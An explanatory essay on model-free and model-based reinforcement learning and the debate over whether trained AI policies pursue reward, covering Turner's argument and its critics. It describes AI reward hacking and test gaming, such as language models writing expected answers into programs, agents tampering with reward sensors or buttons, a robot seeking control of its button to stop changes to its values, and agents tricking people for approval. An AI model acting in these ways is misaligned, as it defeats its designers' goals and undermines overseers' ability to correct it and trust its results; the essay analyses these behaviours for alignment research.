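# Model-Free and Model-Based Learning, and Whether Learned AI Policies Track Reward

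## Learning from past reward and learning by predicting consequences

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trying actions and receiving a reward, a number that scores the result. Engineers have used it to build programs that play Go and video games, to control robots and, more recently, to train the large language models behind chat assistants. The agent is the program that acts, and the environment is everything it acts on.

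Reinforcement learning methods fall into two broad families. *Reinforcement Learning*, an early survey by Kaelbling, Littman and Moore (1996), describes one as learning a controller without learning a model, and the other as learning a model and using it to derive a controller. A model here is anything that predicts what will follow from an action. Model-free learning adjusts the agent's behaviour based on rewards it has already received. Model-based learning predicts consequences and uses the predictions to choose actions or train the agent. Psychologists make much the same distinction between habits and goal-directed behaviour, which they tell apart by spoiling a food that an animal has learned to work for and seeing whether the animal keeps working for it.

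The distinction matters for predicting what an AI system trained this way will pursue after training. It might pursue the reward itself, something that merely accompanied reward during training, or what its designers intended. Researchers disagree about which to expect, and much of the disagreement is about how the agent learned and what kind of computation it performs when it acts.

### A small maze

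Suppose a simulated rat starts in a corridor, one step from a junction where it can turn left or right. The left arm ends in a box with food worth 10, and the right arm ends in a box with food worth 4. Reaching either box ends the trip.

A state is a description of the situation that includes whatever matters for what happens next. In this maze, the state can be just the rat's position. An action is a move the agent can make in a given state, and the policy is the rule the agent uses to choose among them. For a maze this small, the policy can be a list with one entry per square. In most modern systems it is a neural network, a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called parameters.

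The reward is the number that arrives after each action: 0 for the step out of the corridor, then 10 or 4 at the box. Since an action can pay off much later, the agent needs a measure that looks further than the next number. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, defines the return from time t as the sum of the rewards from then on, with later rewards counting for less:

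Gₜ = rₜ + γ rₜ₊₁ + γ² rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a trip from the corridor to the left box has a return of 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, and a trip to the right box has a return of 3.6. One can read 1 − γ as the chance that the trip is cut short at each step, so food two steps away is a little less certain than food one step away.

A value function estimates the return an agent will receive. The value of a state, V(s), is the expected return from that state onwards, and the value of an action, Q(s, a), is the expected return after taking action a in state s. Values depend on the policy as well as the maze. The corridor has a value of 9 for a rat that always turns left and 3.6 for one that always turns right. Unlike reward, which comes from outside the agent, value is the agent's own estimate and can be wrong.

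### Two updates that use only past reward

Q-learning is the textbook example of a model-free method. It keeps one number for each action in each state, and after every step it revises the number for the action just taken:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η × ( r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) )

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the agent's new state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. The learning rate η, also between 0 and 1, sets the size of the correction. The update moves the old estimate part of the way towards a new one, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. When the step ends the trip, there is no next action, so the new estimate is r.

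Suppose every value starts at zero and the learning rate is 0.5. The first left turn earns a reward of 10, which raises the value of turning left to 5. The second raises it to 7.5, the third to 8.75, and further trips bring it close to 10. The corridor's value rises later because the step out of it earns no reward. It is still zero after the first trip and reaches 2.25 on the second, halfway to the discounted value of turning left, 0.9 × 5. Value spreads backwards from the food in this way, square by square. For the left arm, the rule stores only the value of turning left, not the fact that the arm leads to a box or that the box holds food.

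Policy-gradient methods can do without the table of values and adjust the parameters of the policy, written θ, directly. The simplest of them, REINFORCE, runs one whole trip and then applies

θ ← θ + η Σₖ γᵏ⁻¹ Gₖ ∇ log π(aₖ | sₖ)

where π(aₖ | sₖ) is the probability that the policy gave to the action it took at step k, Gₖ is the return from that step on, and the gradient ∇ log π is the change in the parameters that would raise that probability fastest. In words, the update makes the actions of this trip more probable, in proportion to the return that followed them. Developers train language models with more elaborate relatives of this rule.

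If every reward is positive, the update strengthens every action the agent takes, including the right turn that pays only 4. Left wins because its push is larger. To see this, let a single parameter θ control the probability p of turning left (θ is the log-odds, so p rises with it), and count the junction as the first step. A left turn raises θ by η × 10 × (1 − p) and happens with probability p. A right turn lowers it by η × 4 × p and happens with probability 1 − p. The average change per trip is therefore

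η × p × (1 − p) × (10 − 4)

which is positive, so p climbs towards 1. The formula contains the returns of trips actually made and the probabilities of actions actually available, and it has no term for what the agent expects the maze to do.

### Choosing by prediction

A planner needs more information. A transition model, p(s′ | s, a), gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. A reward model, R(s, a), gives the reward to expect from the action. A one-step planner works out, for each action,

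R(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

with the sum running over the possible next states, and takes the action with the highest result. At the junction this comes to 10 for left and 4 for right, because the trip ends at the box and nothing follows. In the corridor, the step forward comes to 0 + 0.9 × V(junction).

The same calculation can look several steps ahead, but the time it takes grows quickly. Murphy gives the time for an exhaustive search as the product of the number of states and the number of actions, raised to the power of the number of steps. Most planners therefore stop early and use a stored value for everything beyond that point.

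Model-based methods can often learn from less experience than model-free methods, which may need to interact with the environment many times before they find a good policy. Needing many trials is a serious drawback when each one involves a real robot. A learned model can replace some of those trials, but its errors then carry over into the plans.

### When the food becomes worthless

Model-free and model-based learners can behave identically as long as the maze stays the same. Suppose a Q-learning rat with a learning rate of 0.5 has learned to value turning left at 10 and turning right at 4, and always takes the higher-valued turn. Overnight, the food on the left becomes worthless. A one-step planner faces the same change, but its reward model receives the new value before the first trip.

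| Trip after the change | Stored value of left | Stored value of right | Q-learner turns | Reward received | New value of left | Planner turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 4 | left | 0 | 5 | right |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | left | 0 | 2.5 | right |
| 3 | 2.5 | 4 | right | 4 | 2.5 | right |

The model-free learner needs two bad visits before it changes arms. It would need only one at a learning rate of 1, and nine at a rate of 0.1. Designers accept the delay because a learner that makes large changes to its values after every unexpected result also overreacts to chance.

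A rat that learns by REINFORCE can be slower still. Suppose it turns left 90 per cent of the time and has a learning rate of 0.1. A left turn now returns 0, and REINFORCE multiplies each update by the return, so turning left doesn't change the policy. The policy changes only when the rat turns right, and the first right turn lowers the probability of turning left to about 86 per cent. Practitioners usually subtract a baseline from the return, typically an estimate of the state's value. With a baseline of 9.4, the rat's average return before the change, finding the left box empty does lower the probability of turning left, but one visit only takes it from 90 to about 89 per cent.

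The planner switched at once because its reward model already contained the food's new value. If it had to estimate that value from its own visits, with the same learning rate of 0.5, its estimate would fall just as slowly, through 5 and 2.5. But those visits need not begin with a left turn. If the planner is placed directly in the left box and finds the worthless food twice, it turns right on its next run. The same experience doesn't change the Q-learner's value for turning left, because only a left turn can update it.

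A planner can also predict correctly where an action will lead and still choose badly, because the value it assigns to that place comes from earlier rewards. For example, the corridor could have a side door with food worth 6 behind it. While the left food is good, walking on is worth 9, so it is better than taking the door. Once the left food is worthless, walking on is worth 3.6 and the door is better. A planner that looks two steps ahead takes the door, but a one-step planner looks only as far as the junction, uses the junction's stored value of 10, and walks on. The Q-learner's value for walking on stays at 9 during the first trip, then falls to 6.75 on the second and about 5.2 on the third, so it takes the door on the fourth.

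### Designs that combine the two

Many systems mix stored values with prediction. Dyna, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed around 1990, applies the Q-learning update to real steps and also uses those steps to learn a model. Between real steps, it uses the model to generate simulated steps and applies the same update to them. In the maze, the model can learn from one real visit to the spoiled food that the left box gives no reward. A simulated second visit then lowers the value of going left from 5 to 2.5 before the rat moves again. To choose an action, a Dyna agent still only looks up its stored values.

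DeepMind's AlphaZero plays Go, chess and shogi, and its programmers supplied the rules of each game as the model. For each position, a neural network estimates the outcome, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win, and assigns a probability to each move. The program then simulates many continuations using Monte Carlo tree search. The move probabilities steer the search towards promising branches, and the outcome estimate stands in for the rest of the game wherever the search stops. Training moves the network's two outputs closer to the value and move preferences the search produced, so the next search starts from better estimates.

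MuZero, its successor, learns its own model instead of starting from the rules. According to Murphy, that model has to predict the immediate reward, the future reward, and the policy that the search will recommend. It makes these predictions using an internal representation that the network develops during training. The objective does not require this representation to depict the board or the screen, so MuZero learns whatever about its world helps it predict reward and choose actions. A later variant, EfficientZero, adds a penalty for errors in the model's prediction of its own next internal state, and that penalty accounted for the largest part of EfficientZero's improvement.

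In all of these designs, the model and the value function are separate, explicit components that an engineer can identify. A large network trained by a model-free method often lacks this explicit separation.

### The algorithm and the network it trains

The label "model-free" describes a training procedure. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a survey of methods that reason explicitly about uncertainty, calls methods model-free when they "do not explicitly learn a system model" and use only sample trajectories from direct interaction. This definition does not limit what the trained network contains. A network with millions of parameters, trained to earn a high return in a complicated world, might learn information that predicts how the world responds to actions, because that information helps it choose among them.

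Murphy's general diagram of an agent separates the policy from the learning algorithm. The policy takes the agent's internal state as input and produces an action. The learning algorithm takes in observations, actions and rewards and adjusts the policy's parameters on a slower timescale. The policy need not receive reward as an input, although designers can include it in the observations, and an agent may also find out about it in other ways, such as by reading a description of how its score works.

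Whether an agent's training used a model doesn't determine whether the agent compares predicted consequences when it acts. Training with a model can produce an agent that doesn't make this comparison, and training without one can produce an agent that does.

| Agent | Did an explicit model take part in training? | Does the agent compare predicted consequences when it acts? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning with a table | No | No |
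| Dyna with a table | Yes | No |
| MuZero | Yes | Yes |
| Large network trained by policy gradient | No | Possibly; researchers have to examine the network |

The technical literature suggests why the last entry has to remain open. Murphy observes that policies with a memory summarise the past implicitly, and that they typically will not plan actions to gather information because they do not represent uncertainty explicitly. He adds that such behaviour can still arise through meta-learning, which trains an agent on many related tasks until it adapts quickly to new ones. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) discusses robots in which one network maps sensor readings straight to movements, blurring the traditional boundaries between perceiving, reasoning and acting. The textbook maintains that a robot must still have each of these capabilities to some degree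 to work. That is an engineering judgement about what the whole system must achieve, and it does not establish that any particular network weighs several courses of action before choosing one.

Behaviour in familiar conditions also doesn't show whether an agent is model-free or model-based. Before the food went bad, the Q-learner and the planner both turned left on every trip, so an observer with a complete record of those trips could not have told them apart. The difference shows only when the environment changes or someone looks inside the network.

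### What designers want, what they program and what the agent receives

So far, "reward" has meant the number in the update rule. People arguing about what agents pursue often confuse that number with other things, three of which need separate names.

The intended goal is what the designers want the agent to do. Suppose they want the rat to find the best food. A computer cannot evaluate that goal directly, so they write a program that gives a reward of 10 when a pressure plate in the left box registers a weight and 4 when the plate in the right box does. This is the reward as programmed, and it approximates the intended goal only while the better food is on the left. Murphy gives an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom of how the two can differ. A user rewards an agent for making as many paper clips as possible but forgets to specify the constraints, and an optimal agent may then convert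 the whole world into a paper clip factory. Researchers use the term "reward hacking" for cases where an agent earns high reward in a way that defeats the intended goal.

The programmed reward covers even situations the agent never enters, while the reward experienced in training is limited to what happened. Suppose a rat starts with all its values at zero, always takes the higher-valued turn, and happens to turn right on its first trip. The value of right becomes 2 while left stays at 0, so the rat turns right forever, and the programmed reward of 10 on the left never affects its behaviour. Designers guard against this by having the agent sometimes act at random, which helps in a two-armed maze but much less in an environment with more situations than any training run could visit.

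The convergence results for Q-learning and policy-gradient methods do not show that a large network, after a finite amount of training, acts so as to maximise the reward that its designers programmed. If Q-learning stores its values in a table, shrinks its learning rates on a suitable schedule, and tries every action in every state infinitely often, the values provably converge to the optimal ones, which would make the agent a maximiser of the programmed reward. With a network in place of the table, the values may diverge. Policy-gradient methods converge, for many common kinds of policy, to a local optimum, a policy that no small adjustment improves but that may fall well short of the best.

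Sutton's well-known "reward hypothesis" proposes that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising expected cumulative reward. Murphy comments that its truth depends on what one means by "goals and purposes". Even if the hypothesis holds, it means that designers can express a goal as a reward, but does not establish whether the trained network has adopted that goal.

### Three senses of "tracking reward"

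The claim that a trained policy tracks reward might mean that past reward shaped it. This is true of every agent trained by reinforcement learning, including all those discussed so far, because the updates are computed from reward. The Q-learner that turned left towards worthless food was tracking reward in this sense, even though it received none for doing so.

The phrase might also mean that the agent earns high reward now. This describes the agent's performance, which can be checked from its score, but doesn't explain why it behaves as it does. Suppose the left arm had always been darker, and training had produced a rat that heads for the dark. The rat would score perfectly until someone moved the lamp. It would then still run competently to the dark arm, whether or not there was food in it. Researchers call this type of failure goal misgeneralisation.

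In the strongest sense of tracking reward, an agent acts in order to get reward. Such a reward-seeking agent represents what will be rewarded and chooses its actions because of that representation, whatever its designers intended. This requires more than a good score or the ability to plan. A planner that predicts food and ranks outcomes by how much food they contain is planning for food. Distinguishing it from a reward-seeker requires a case where the option with more food gives less reward. Suppose the Q-learner and the planner both learn, before they set off, that the plate in the right box now gives a reward of 20 but the box is empty, while the left box still holds good food and gives a reward of 10. A planner that pursues food goes left, and one that seeks reward goes right. The Q-learner also goes left, because it has no way to use the new information.

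An explicit planner such as MuZero comes close to seeking reward by construction, because its designers built it to predict the programmed reward and choose actions using that prediction. But the reward model it uses is an estimate learned from experience, and so is the value function it applies where the search stops. If either estimate is wrong in an unfamiliar situation, the agent still follows it. For a network without such labelled parts, it is an open question whether anything inside plays the role of the reward model and, if so, whether it predicts the reward or something that was correlated with it.

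The three senses do not entail one another, though people casually speak as if they did. Evidence that training changed a policy supports only the weakest sense, and a high score is compatible with several motives. Evidence for reward-seeking has to show that the agent's behaviour changes when only its information about the reward changes.

### Four positions

Four views on what trained policies pursue have shaped the debate. The first is that reward strengthens some computations in the network and weakens others, which shapes the policy without making reward its goal, so there is no general reason to expect an agent that wants reward. The second is that this holds for simple learners but not for capable ones, because an agent that models its world well enough to plan will work out what produces its reward and pursue that, interfering with the reward process if it can. The third is that planning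 does not lead to reward itself, because a planner ranks the futures it predicts by values it learned from past experience, and these may attach to food, darkness, or anything else that preceded reward. The fourth is that any motive that leads to high-scoring behaviour will survive the selection pressure of training, whether it is a desire for reward, a wish to do what the designers wanted, or an unrelated aim that good performance happens to serve, and one cannot tell from the training score alone which of these a given system has.

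## The view that reward shapes a policy without becoming its goal

The best-known statement of this view is *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), by the AI safety researcher Alex Turner. He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. For example, a reward optimizer would choose reward without pizza over eating a pizza that brings no reward. The definition covers only what an agent chooses, so an agent can meet it without explicitly representing reward.

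Turner claims that deep reinforcement learning, which uses large neural networks, will not in general produce such agents. He allows that capable agents may come to care about reward to some extent, as some people do, but doubts it will be their main motive. He also denies that a reward function represents how good each outcome is. If a designer gives a robot 10 points for putting trash away, the points change the robot's network, and the robot may or may not come to value clean floors as a result, even if the designer thinks of the points as the worth of a clean floor.

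Other researchers had already made part of this case. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, analysed the case where a trained network is itself an optimizer whose objective may differ from the one used to train it. Vladimir Mikulik, a co-author, gave an informal version in *Utility ≠ Reward*, adapted from a talk in 2019. He distinguished "optimised" from "optimising", arguing that training uses reward to optimise an agent, but the agent need not be optimising for reward. *Models Don't "Get Reward"*, a post from December 2022, makes a similar point in its title, since the policy itself need not receive the reward.

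Turner goes further than Mikulik. In their 2019 paper, Hubinger and colleagues call reward the "base objective", whereas Turner thinks reward need not be an objective at all. Chris van Merwijk replied that this was a difference of wording, because the paper's argument already depended on seeing training as reinforcing computations in the network. Turner later reread Mikulik's essay and granted that at least some researchers had understood the point before him.

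### How reward changes an agent

Turner blames the confusion partly on how textbooks describe reinforcement learning. He quotes the survey by Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, in which the agent's job is to find a policy that maximises a long-run measure of reinforcement. In the discussion under *Reward is not the optimization target*, the researcher Daniel Filan defended that sentence as a correct account of what the training algorithm does, whereas Turner's claim is about the policy. Richard Ngo, another researcher, suggested always saying whether one means the algorithm's target or the policy's.

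His main example is a person eating pizza with friends. The taste triggers a reward in the brain, which strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to it, such as "the pizza shop is nearby" or the decision to raise the slice. Reward does not automatically create thoughts about reward. But if the person had been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, reward would have strengthened that thought too, and enough repetition could produce someone who wants reward for its own sake.

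The policy-gradient update shows the same thing in numbers. Let a cleaning robot choose between binning a piece of trash and ignoring it. The log-odds of binning are a weighted sum of two signals in its network. Signal x₁ is 1 when the network registers trash in view, and signal x₂ is 1 when it registers that binning will bring reward. When the robot bins the trash and receives a reward R, REINFORCE changes each weight by

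Δwᵢ = η × R × (1 − p) × xᵢ

where p is the probability of binning and η is the learning rate. With both weights at zero, p is 0.5. If the reward is 10 and the learning rate 0.1, the weight on the trash signal rises by 0.5. The weight on the reward signal rises by the same amount if that signal was active, and otherwise stays at zero.

The timing of a signal also matters. Once the trash signal has raised the probability of binning to 0.99, a reward signal that becomes active for the first time gains only 0.01 per success, a fiftieth of what it would have gained at the start. Turner argues in the discussion that when a habit already produces the rewarded action, a later motive for the same action gains little.

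This calculation assumes that both signals already exist, but training can also create new ones. Turner originally wrote that reward reinforces the computations that came before it. In November 2022 he withdrew this as a general claim about policy-gradient methods, writing instead that reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, had pressed him on a related point, asking how the language model GPT-3 came to think about the meanings of words if training can only build on thoughts that are already there.

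Turner answered that an agent learning to leave a maze has to tell exits from walls to choose the right move, but has no comparable need to represent the place in computer memory that holds its reward. This answer works for a maze but is weaker when a grader with predictable quirks sets the reward, because a network that represents those quirks can choose higher-scoring actions.

### The trash and the button

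Turner next considers an agent that does know where its reward comes from. A person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can, and the robot learns to pick up any trash it sees and bin it. It then discovers that the button updates its network, and considers pressing the button itself. Turner asks why it would, since pressing would make it more likely to press again, but its training has never reinforced decisions made for the sake of such updates. The robot can know that the button produces reward without being motivated to press it.

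The robot may even have a reason to leave the button alone. If it values putting trash away and can predict that pressing the button would make it care about the button, it can also predict that less trash would reach the can. Turner expects the same reasoning from agents with most other values, since an agent that stops caring about a goal will usually do less to achieve it. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner helped produce the essay, remarks that the robot would probably still want control of the button, to prevent changes to its values that it would not endorse. This might alarm its designers just as much as reward-seeking would, but Pope classes it as power-seeking.

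The argument depends on the order in which the robot learns. It has to care about trash before it discovers the button, and understand what pressing the button does before it has pressed it very often. If it hits the button by accident early in training, the update makes further presses more likely. Turner advises keeping the button out of reach until the robot can foresee the consequences of pressing it.

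Filan described a similar story, which Turner accepted as a fair account of his view, about an agent that receives reward when humans approve of its actions. Training first reinforces honest and considerate behaviour. Once the agent can see that tricking people would also earn approval, it stays well away from doing so to avoid becoming the kind of agent that tricks people. Filan himself doubted the story, because he thought that training in a complicated environment also reinforces a habit of trying new things in case they turn out well, and that this habit would push the agent towards some disguised form of manipulation.

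Turner's evidence that learners do behave this way comes from people, who mostly don't try to stimulate their reward circuits directly. He thinks this is because they have learned to care about other things, such as their dogs, and stimulating those circuits would make them care less about them. But in a footnote, Turner says he thinks most people, unless very hungry, would choose the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure. If pleasure is the brain's reward, they are choosing as a reward optimizer would. Turner says he doesn't know how pleasure and reward are related, so the human case supports his view less clearly than the main text suggests.

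### Does training select for agents that want reward?

The most natural objection is that training favours policies with high reward, so it should eventually find policies that aim at reward. Turner replies that selecting for something does not guarantee an agent that pursues it, and he compares training to evolution. Natural selection favoured inclusive genetic fitness, roughly a creature's success in passing on its genes through its own offspring and other relatives. But it produced people who want food, friends and children, and who do not generally try to maximise copies of their genes.

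The comparison with evolution refutes the objection as a general rule, but it doesn't show how often selection produces agents that want what they were selected for. Christiano pointed out that people have a fairly strong desire for thriving grandchildren, and that further selection would probably strengthen it. The two cases also differ in that early humans had no concept of a gene, so evolution could not have made them want anything for their genes, whereas a language model has been trained on text about reward before its reinforcement learning begins.

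Turner's more direct reply doesn't depend on evolution. Suppose an agent receives reward in training exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around. Selecting for reward then equally selects for reaching the goal and for reaching red objects, so it doesn't favor an agent that wants reward over one that wants red objects. The same is true of anything else that always accompanies reward.

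But real rewards rarely match the task perfectly. Christiano argues that once a system understands the world well, choosing the actions it expects to earn reward will tend to score higher than trying to complete the task, and gradient descent should favour the higher-scoring policy. Turner objects that this explains why reward-seeking ought to appear, but not what sequence of updates would produce it. Lukas Finnveden, another participant in the discussion, suggests that the advantage might come, for example, from training on human ratings, where an agent can almost always do slightly better by working out which action will get the highest rating.

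The cleaning robot gives an idea of how much a small advantage matters. Suppose a grader pays 10 for trash in the bin and 12 for trash under the rug, because the floor looks cleaner. With a learning rate of 0.1, the average update increases the log-odds of hiding the trash by

0.1 × p × (1 − p) × (12 − 10)

where p is now the probability of hiding it. If the robot starts by hiding trash 1 per cent of the time, following the average update takes it to 50 per cent in about 540 attempts. If it starts at one in a million, the same change takes about 5 million attempts. A small mismatch between reward and task can reshape a policy, then, but the speed depends heavily on how often the agent tries the behaviour that exploits it.

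Even after those 540 attempts, the robot may have learned only to hide trash, which also accompanied reward. Reward-seeking would have a clearer advantage if the agent met many mismatches of different kinds, since a single habit of asking what the grader will reward would cover all of them. Turner concedes a similar point, writing that when training covers many tasks, from mazes to sonnets, each task reinforces its own skills only in its own setting, while all of them could reinforce thinking about reward. He adds that such training selects just as strongly for agents that simply do the rewarded activities. That holds only while the grader rewards exactly the activities the designers intended.

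### Do convergence theorems guarantee it?

Another objection is that some reinforcement learning algorithms provably converge to a policy that earns the most reward possible, so enough training might seem bound to produce a reward maximiser. Turner's example is value iteration, which keeps a table of values and repeatedly passes value back from each state to the states that lead to it. If a drug on the other side of the world gave a huge reward, its value would spread back through every stage of the journey until the best policy was to set off at once. If such a theorem applied to people, their learning algorithm could force them into addiction.

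Turner answers that real agents don't meet the conditions of these theorems, such as the endless exploration that Q-learning's guarantee requires. An AI that tried everything even once would quickly destroy itself, so Turner expects that capable agents won't explore this way. Turner thinks the theorems thus give no reason to expect these agents to try out their own reward buttons.

In the discussion he adds that a capable agent could limit its own exploration. He imagines one that has learned to collect raspberries, worth 1 each, and then faces a maze containing a blueberry worth 100. If it foresees that eating the blueberry would make it pursue blueberries in future, it can stay out of the maze. The size of the update depends on p × (1 − p), where p is the probability of eating the blueberry, so if the agent keeps p near zero, even a reward of 100 has almost no effect. Jacob Cannell, a critic,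 found this combination of abilities implausible, arguing that an agent able to predict the update would also predict the larger reward and go for the blueberry.

The theorems do not settle whether training will in practice miss the behaviours that lead to reward-seeking, and Turner's case is less secure on this question. Oliver Sourbut, another commenter, noted that reinforcement learning algorithms exist largely to explore enough to find what earns reward. Simulations make this exploration easier because developers can reset them after every failure. Unlike a robot that drives off a cliff, a coding agent that breaks its test environment can start again a moment later.

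### How far the argument reaches

In September 2023 Turner added a note to the essay saying that it addresses model-free policy-gradient methods, including REINFORCE and the later, related PPO. In the original text, he said he had also considered a few model-based set-ups and thought the main lessons carried over, although the set-up would affect which values an agent developed. Readers have sometimes taken the note to mean that his conclusion applies only to model-free policy-gradient methods. When a critic later cited the restriction, Turner replied that it applied to the essay's analysis and not to its lesson.

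He makes an exception for agents that get most of their power from searching directly for reward, such as the theoretical agent AIXI, and he and his critics disagree about whether AlphaZero is one of them. Either way, the wider claim needs separate support, because the argument about which signals an update strengthens relies on the policy-gradient rule, and a planner that computes the reward of each option can act on a new source of reward before any update.

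Language models raise a different difficulty because developers train them to predict text before applying reinforcement learning. Turner acknowledged in 2022 that this earlier training changes the computations an agent starts with, and that he hadn't tried to analyse how. In *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target* (2025), he withdrew one of his earlier arguments. He had argued that reward-seeking would have to develop early in training to become an agent's main goal, when the agent has not yet learned about reward. But a language model has already learned about reward when reinforcement learning begins, so in the cleaning robot's terms, the reward signal could be active from the first attempt, when updates are largest.

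The change removes much of the support that timing gave Turner's original argument. He now considers direct pursuit of reward more likely than he did in 2022, partly because models may have learned from their training text that clever AIs always try to get reward, and may come to act that way. He still expects that ordinary reinforcement learning will not spontaneously produce a reward optimizer.

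### What the view predicts

If Turner is right, an agent in an unfamiliar situation will probably pursue the things that accompanied its reward in training, even when something else now earns the reward. Two agents that end training with the same score could pursue different goals if they learned their habits in a different order. Designers would then have less reason to look for a reward function that is safe to maximise, and more reason to watch which behaviours each reward reinforces, particularly early in training.

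The view is consistent with models cheating. Language models often exploit flaws in their tests, for example by writing the expected answers into a program instead of solving the problem. Turner calls this specification gaming and distinguishes it from trying to increase the reward number for its own sake, as an agent would if it overwrote its reward function. He expects specification gaming to be common and the pursuit of reward for its own sake to be rare, and says that nearly all the reward hacking that researchers have observed is specification gaming.

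A commenter on *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target* argued that an agent that pursues reward and one merely shaped by it would behave almost identically unless they could overwrite the reward number itself. Another replied that developers who expected a true reward optimizer should change their plans, because securing the reward process would become more important than ensuring the agent had learned the right objective. Olli Järviniemi, who had ranked Turner's 2022 essay among the best of its year, later counted Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet's habit of hacking its tests as a real example of reward-seeking. He considers this compatible with the essay's basic point that reward is not by definition an agent's goal.

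Turner agrees that such cases are hard to interpret. A model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do this" might be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, repeating what it has read about AIs, or seeking reward as a means to something else. He has therefore set out what would prove him wrong. A published result would have to show a system that tries to influence its reward signal and, more than 70 per cent of the time across varied tasks, chooses getting a higher signal without doing the task over doing the task without getting a higher signal. This behaviour would have to come from standard reinforcement learning, without instructions or demonstrations that teach the system to maximise reward.

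He adds a stricter test for whether reinforcement learning alone was responsible. The behaviour would pass if, for example, it also appeared in a model whose training text contained nothing about AI.

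## The view that an agent that plans will pursue reward

Turner's account of the cleaning robot assumes that reward has to follow an action before it can make that action more likely. Gwern Branwen, an independent researcher who writes about machine learning, objects that this leaves out agents that plan. A planner can compare actions it has never tried, and if it compares them by predicted reward, it can pursue a new source of reward without first being reinforced for doing so.

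Suppose a robot takes five steps to put a piece of trash in the bin and one step to press its reward button, and each earns a reward of 10. Over the next 100 steps, it would earn 200 by collecting trash or 1,000 by pressing the button. If the robot was trained by REINFORCE and has never pressed the button, there are no presses for the update to reinforce. But if it plans using a model that predicts the button's reward, and chooses the plan with the highest predicted reward, it will start pressing the button immediately.

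Gwern also argues that the better an agent plans, the closer it comes to maximising reward. If a planner picks the plan with the highest estimated return, and each estimate is wrong by at most ε, its choice falls short of the best plan by at most 2ε, because at worst it overrates its choice by ε and underrates the best plan by ε. Halving the errors therefore halves the largest possible loss. But the same bound applies to whatever quantity the planner uses to rank plans. If the robot ranks plans by how much trash they put in the bin, better predictions bring it closer to binning as much trash as possible, and it does not press the button.

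Gwern illustrated the endpoint with a version of the board game Othello in which a player can press a button labelled "win" on the first turn. An optimal agent would press it and never learn to play Othello. Turner doubted that real training gets near this endpoint, because developers stop training large models long before they converge. Gwern agreed that, outside simple problems, most agents will not converge fully.

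Seth Herd, an alignment researcher who used to study the neuroscience of decision-making, thinks Turner's argument applies only to habitual agents, which repeat what earned reward before. In his view, any highly capable agent will also predict the outcomes of its actions and choose among them, and the more capable it is, the more strictly and accurately it will maximise future reward. He thinks people do this too, but badly, because they add up predicted rewards crudely.

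Herd attaches two conditions to this claim. The agent has to choose the actions with the highest estimated sum of future rewards, and its estimates have to be fairly accurate. Greater intelligence would plausibly make the estimates more accurate, but it is less clear why it would make an agent choose by estimated reward, since a planner could instead judge outcomes by what it already values. Herd says that his answer is based on theory, and that some systems will optimise for reward while others will not.

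### AIXI as the limiting case

The clearest example of a planner that pursues reward is AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an agent with unlimited computing power. In this framework, as *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes it, the agent sends out an action and the environment returns an observation and a reward, which can depend on everything that has happened so far. AIXI doesn't know what environment it is in. It therefore considers every computer program that could have produced its history, and gives each plan π the score

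V(π) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) × R(q, π)

The sum runs over those programs q. ℓ(q) is the length of the program in bits, and R(q, π) is the total reward the program would return, up to some time limit, if the agent followed plan π. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so shorter programs count more. AIXI takes the first action of the highest-scoring plan, observes the result, and recalculates.

AIXI seeks reward by construction, because it ranks plans by future reward alone. It uses past rewards as evidence about which environment it is in, and has no habits for them to strengthen.

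*AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of agents of this kind, includes a small grid world where one tile lets the agent alter its own sensors. Once it does, every observation comes with the largest reward the program allows, about 10¹⁶, which is far more than the ordinary rewards in the grid. *AIXIjs* describes this behaviour, called wireheading, as almost by definition the rational choice for an agent that wants to maximise reward. The designers built the tile to illustrate this point, so the demonstration does not show that training a neural network would produce such an agent.

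No computer can run AIXI exactly. Turner, who exempts AIXI from his claim, says that even its computable approximation uses computing power too inefficiently to earn much reward in practice. AIXI shows what better planning leads to if the planner adds up reward, but not whether the agents developers build do this.

### The box and the camera

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that a sufficiently advanced agent would interfere with its reward even if the reward measured exactly what its designers wanted. Cohen explains the argument in a Hear This Idea podcast interview, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, by imagining a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera points at the box, and software reads the number and passes it to the agent as reward.

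The agent can explain its past rewards in at least two ways. In what Cohen calls the distal model, reward equals the number on the box, and in the proximal model, it equals the number the camera sees. The two numbers have always matched, so both models fit the past data. But the agent can test them by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward will equal the number on the paper, which refutes the distal model. From then on, the agent's best plan is to control what the camera sees.

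The argument rests on six assumptions. One is that a sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about its environment, including the source of its reward, at least as well as people do. Cohen's example is an agent that plays one unfamiliar video game after another, with 50 attempts at each. To do well, it has to spend the first few attempts working out what raises the score.

Critics accepted that a capable agent would form such hypotheses but denied that it would have to act on them. One compared the agent to a monk who knows that narcotics would feel more rewarding than meditation but declines them because they would change what he cares about. Cohen replied that his argument does not depend on the agent's deeper motives. If an agent tries to get a higher score, one can work out the consequences without knowing why it wants the score, just as one can predict, without knowing his reasons,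 what would happen if Edward Snowden tried to enter the White House.

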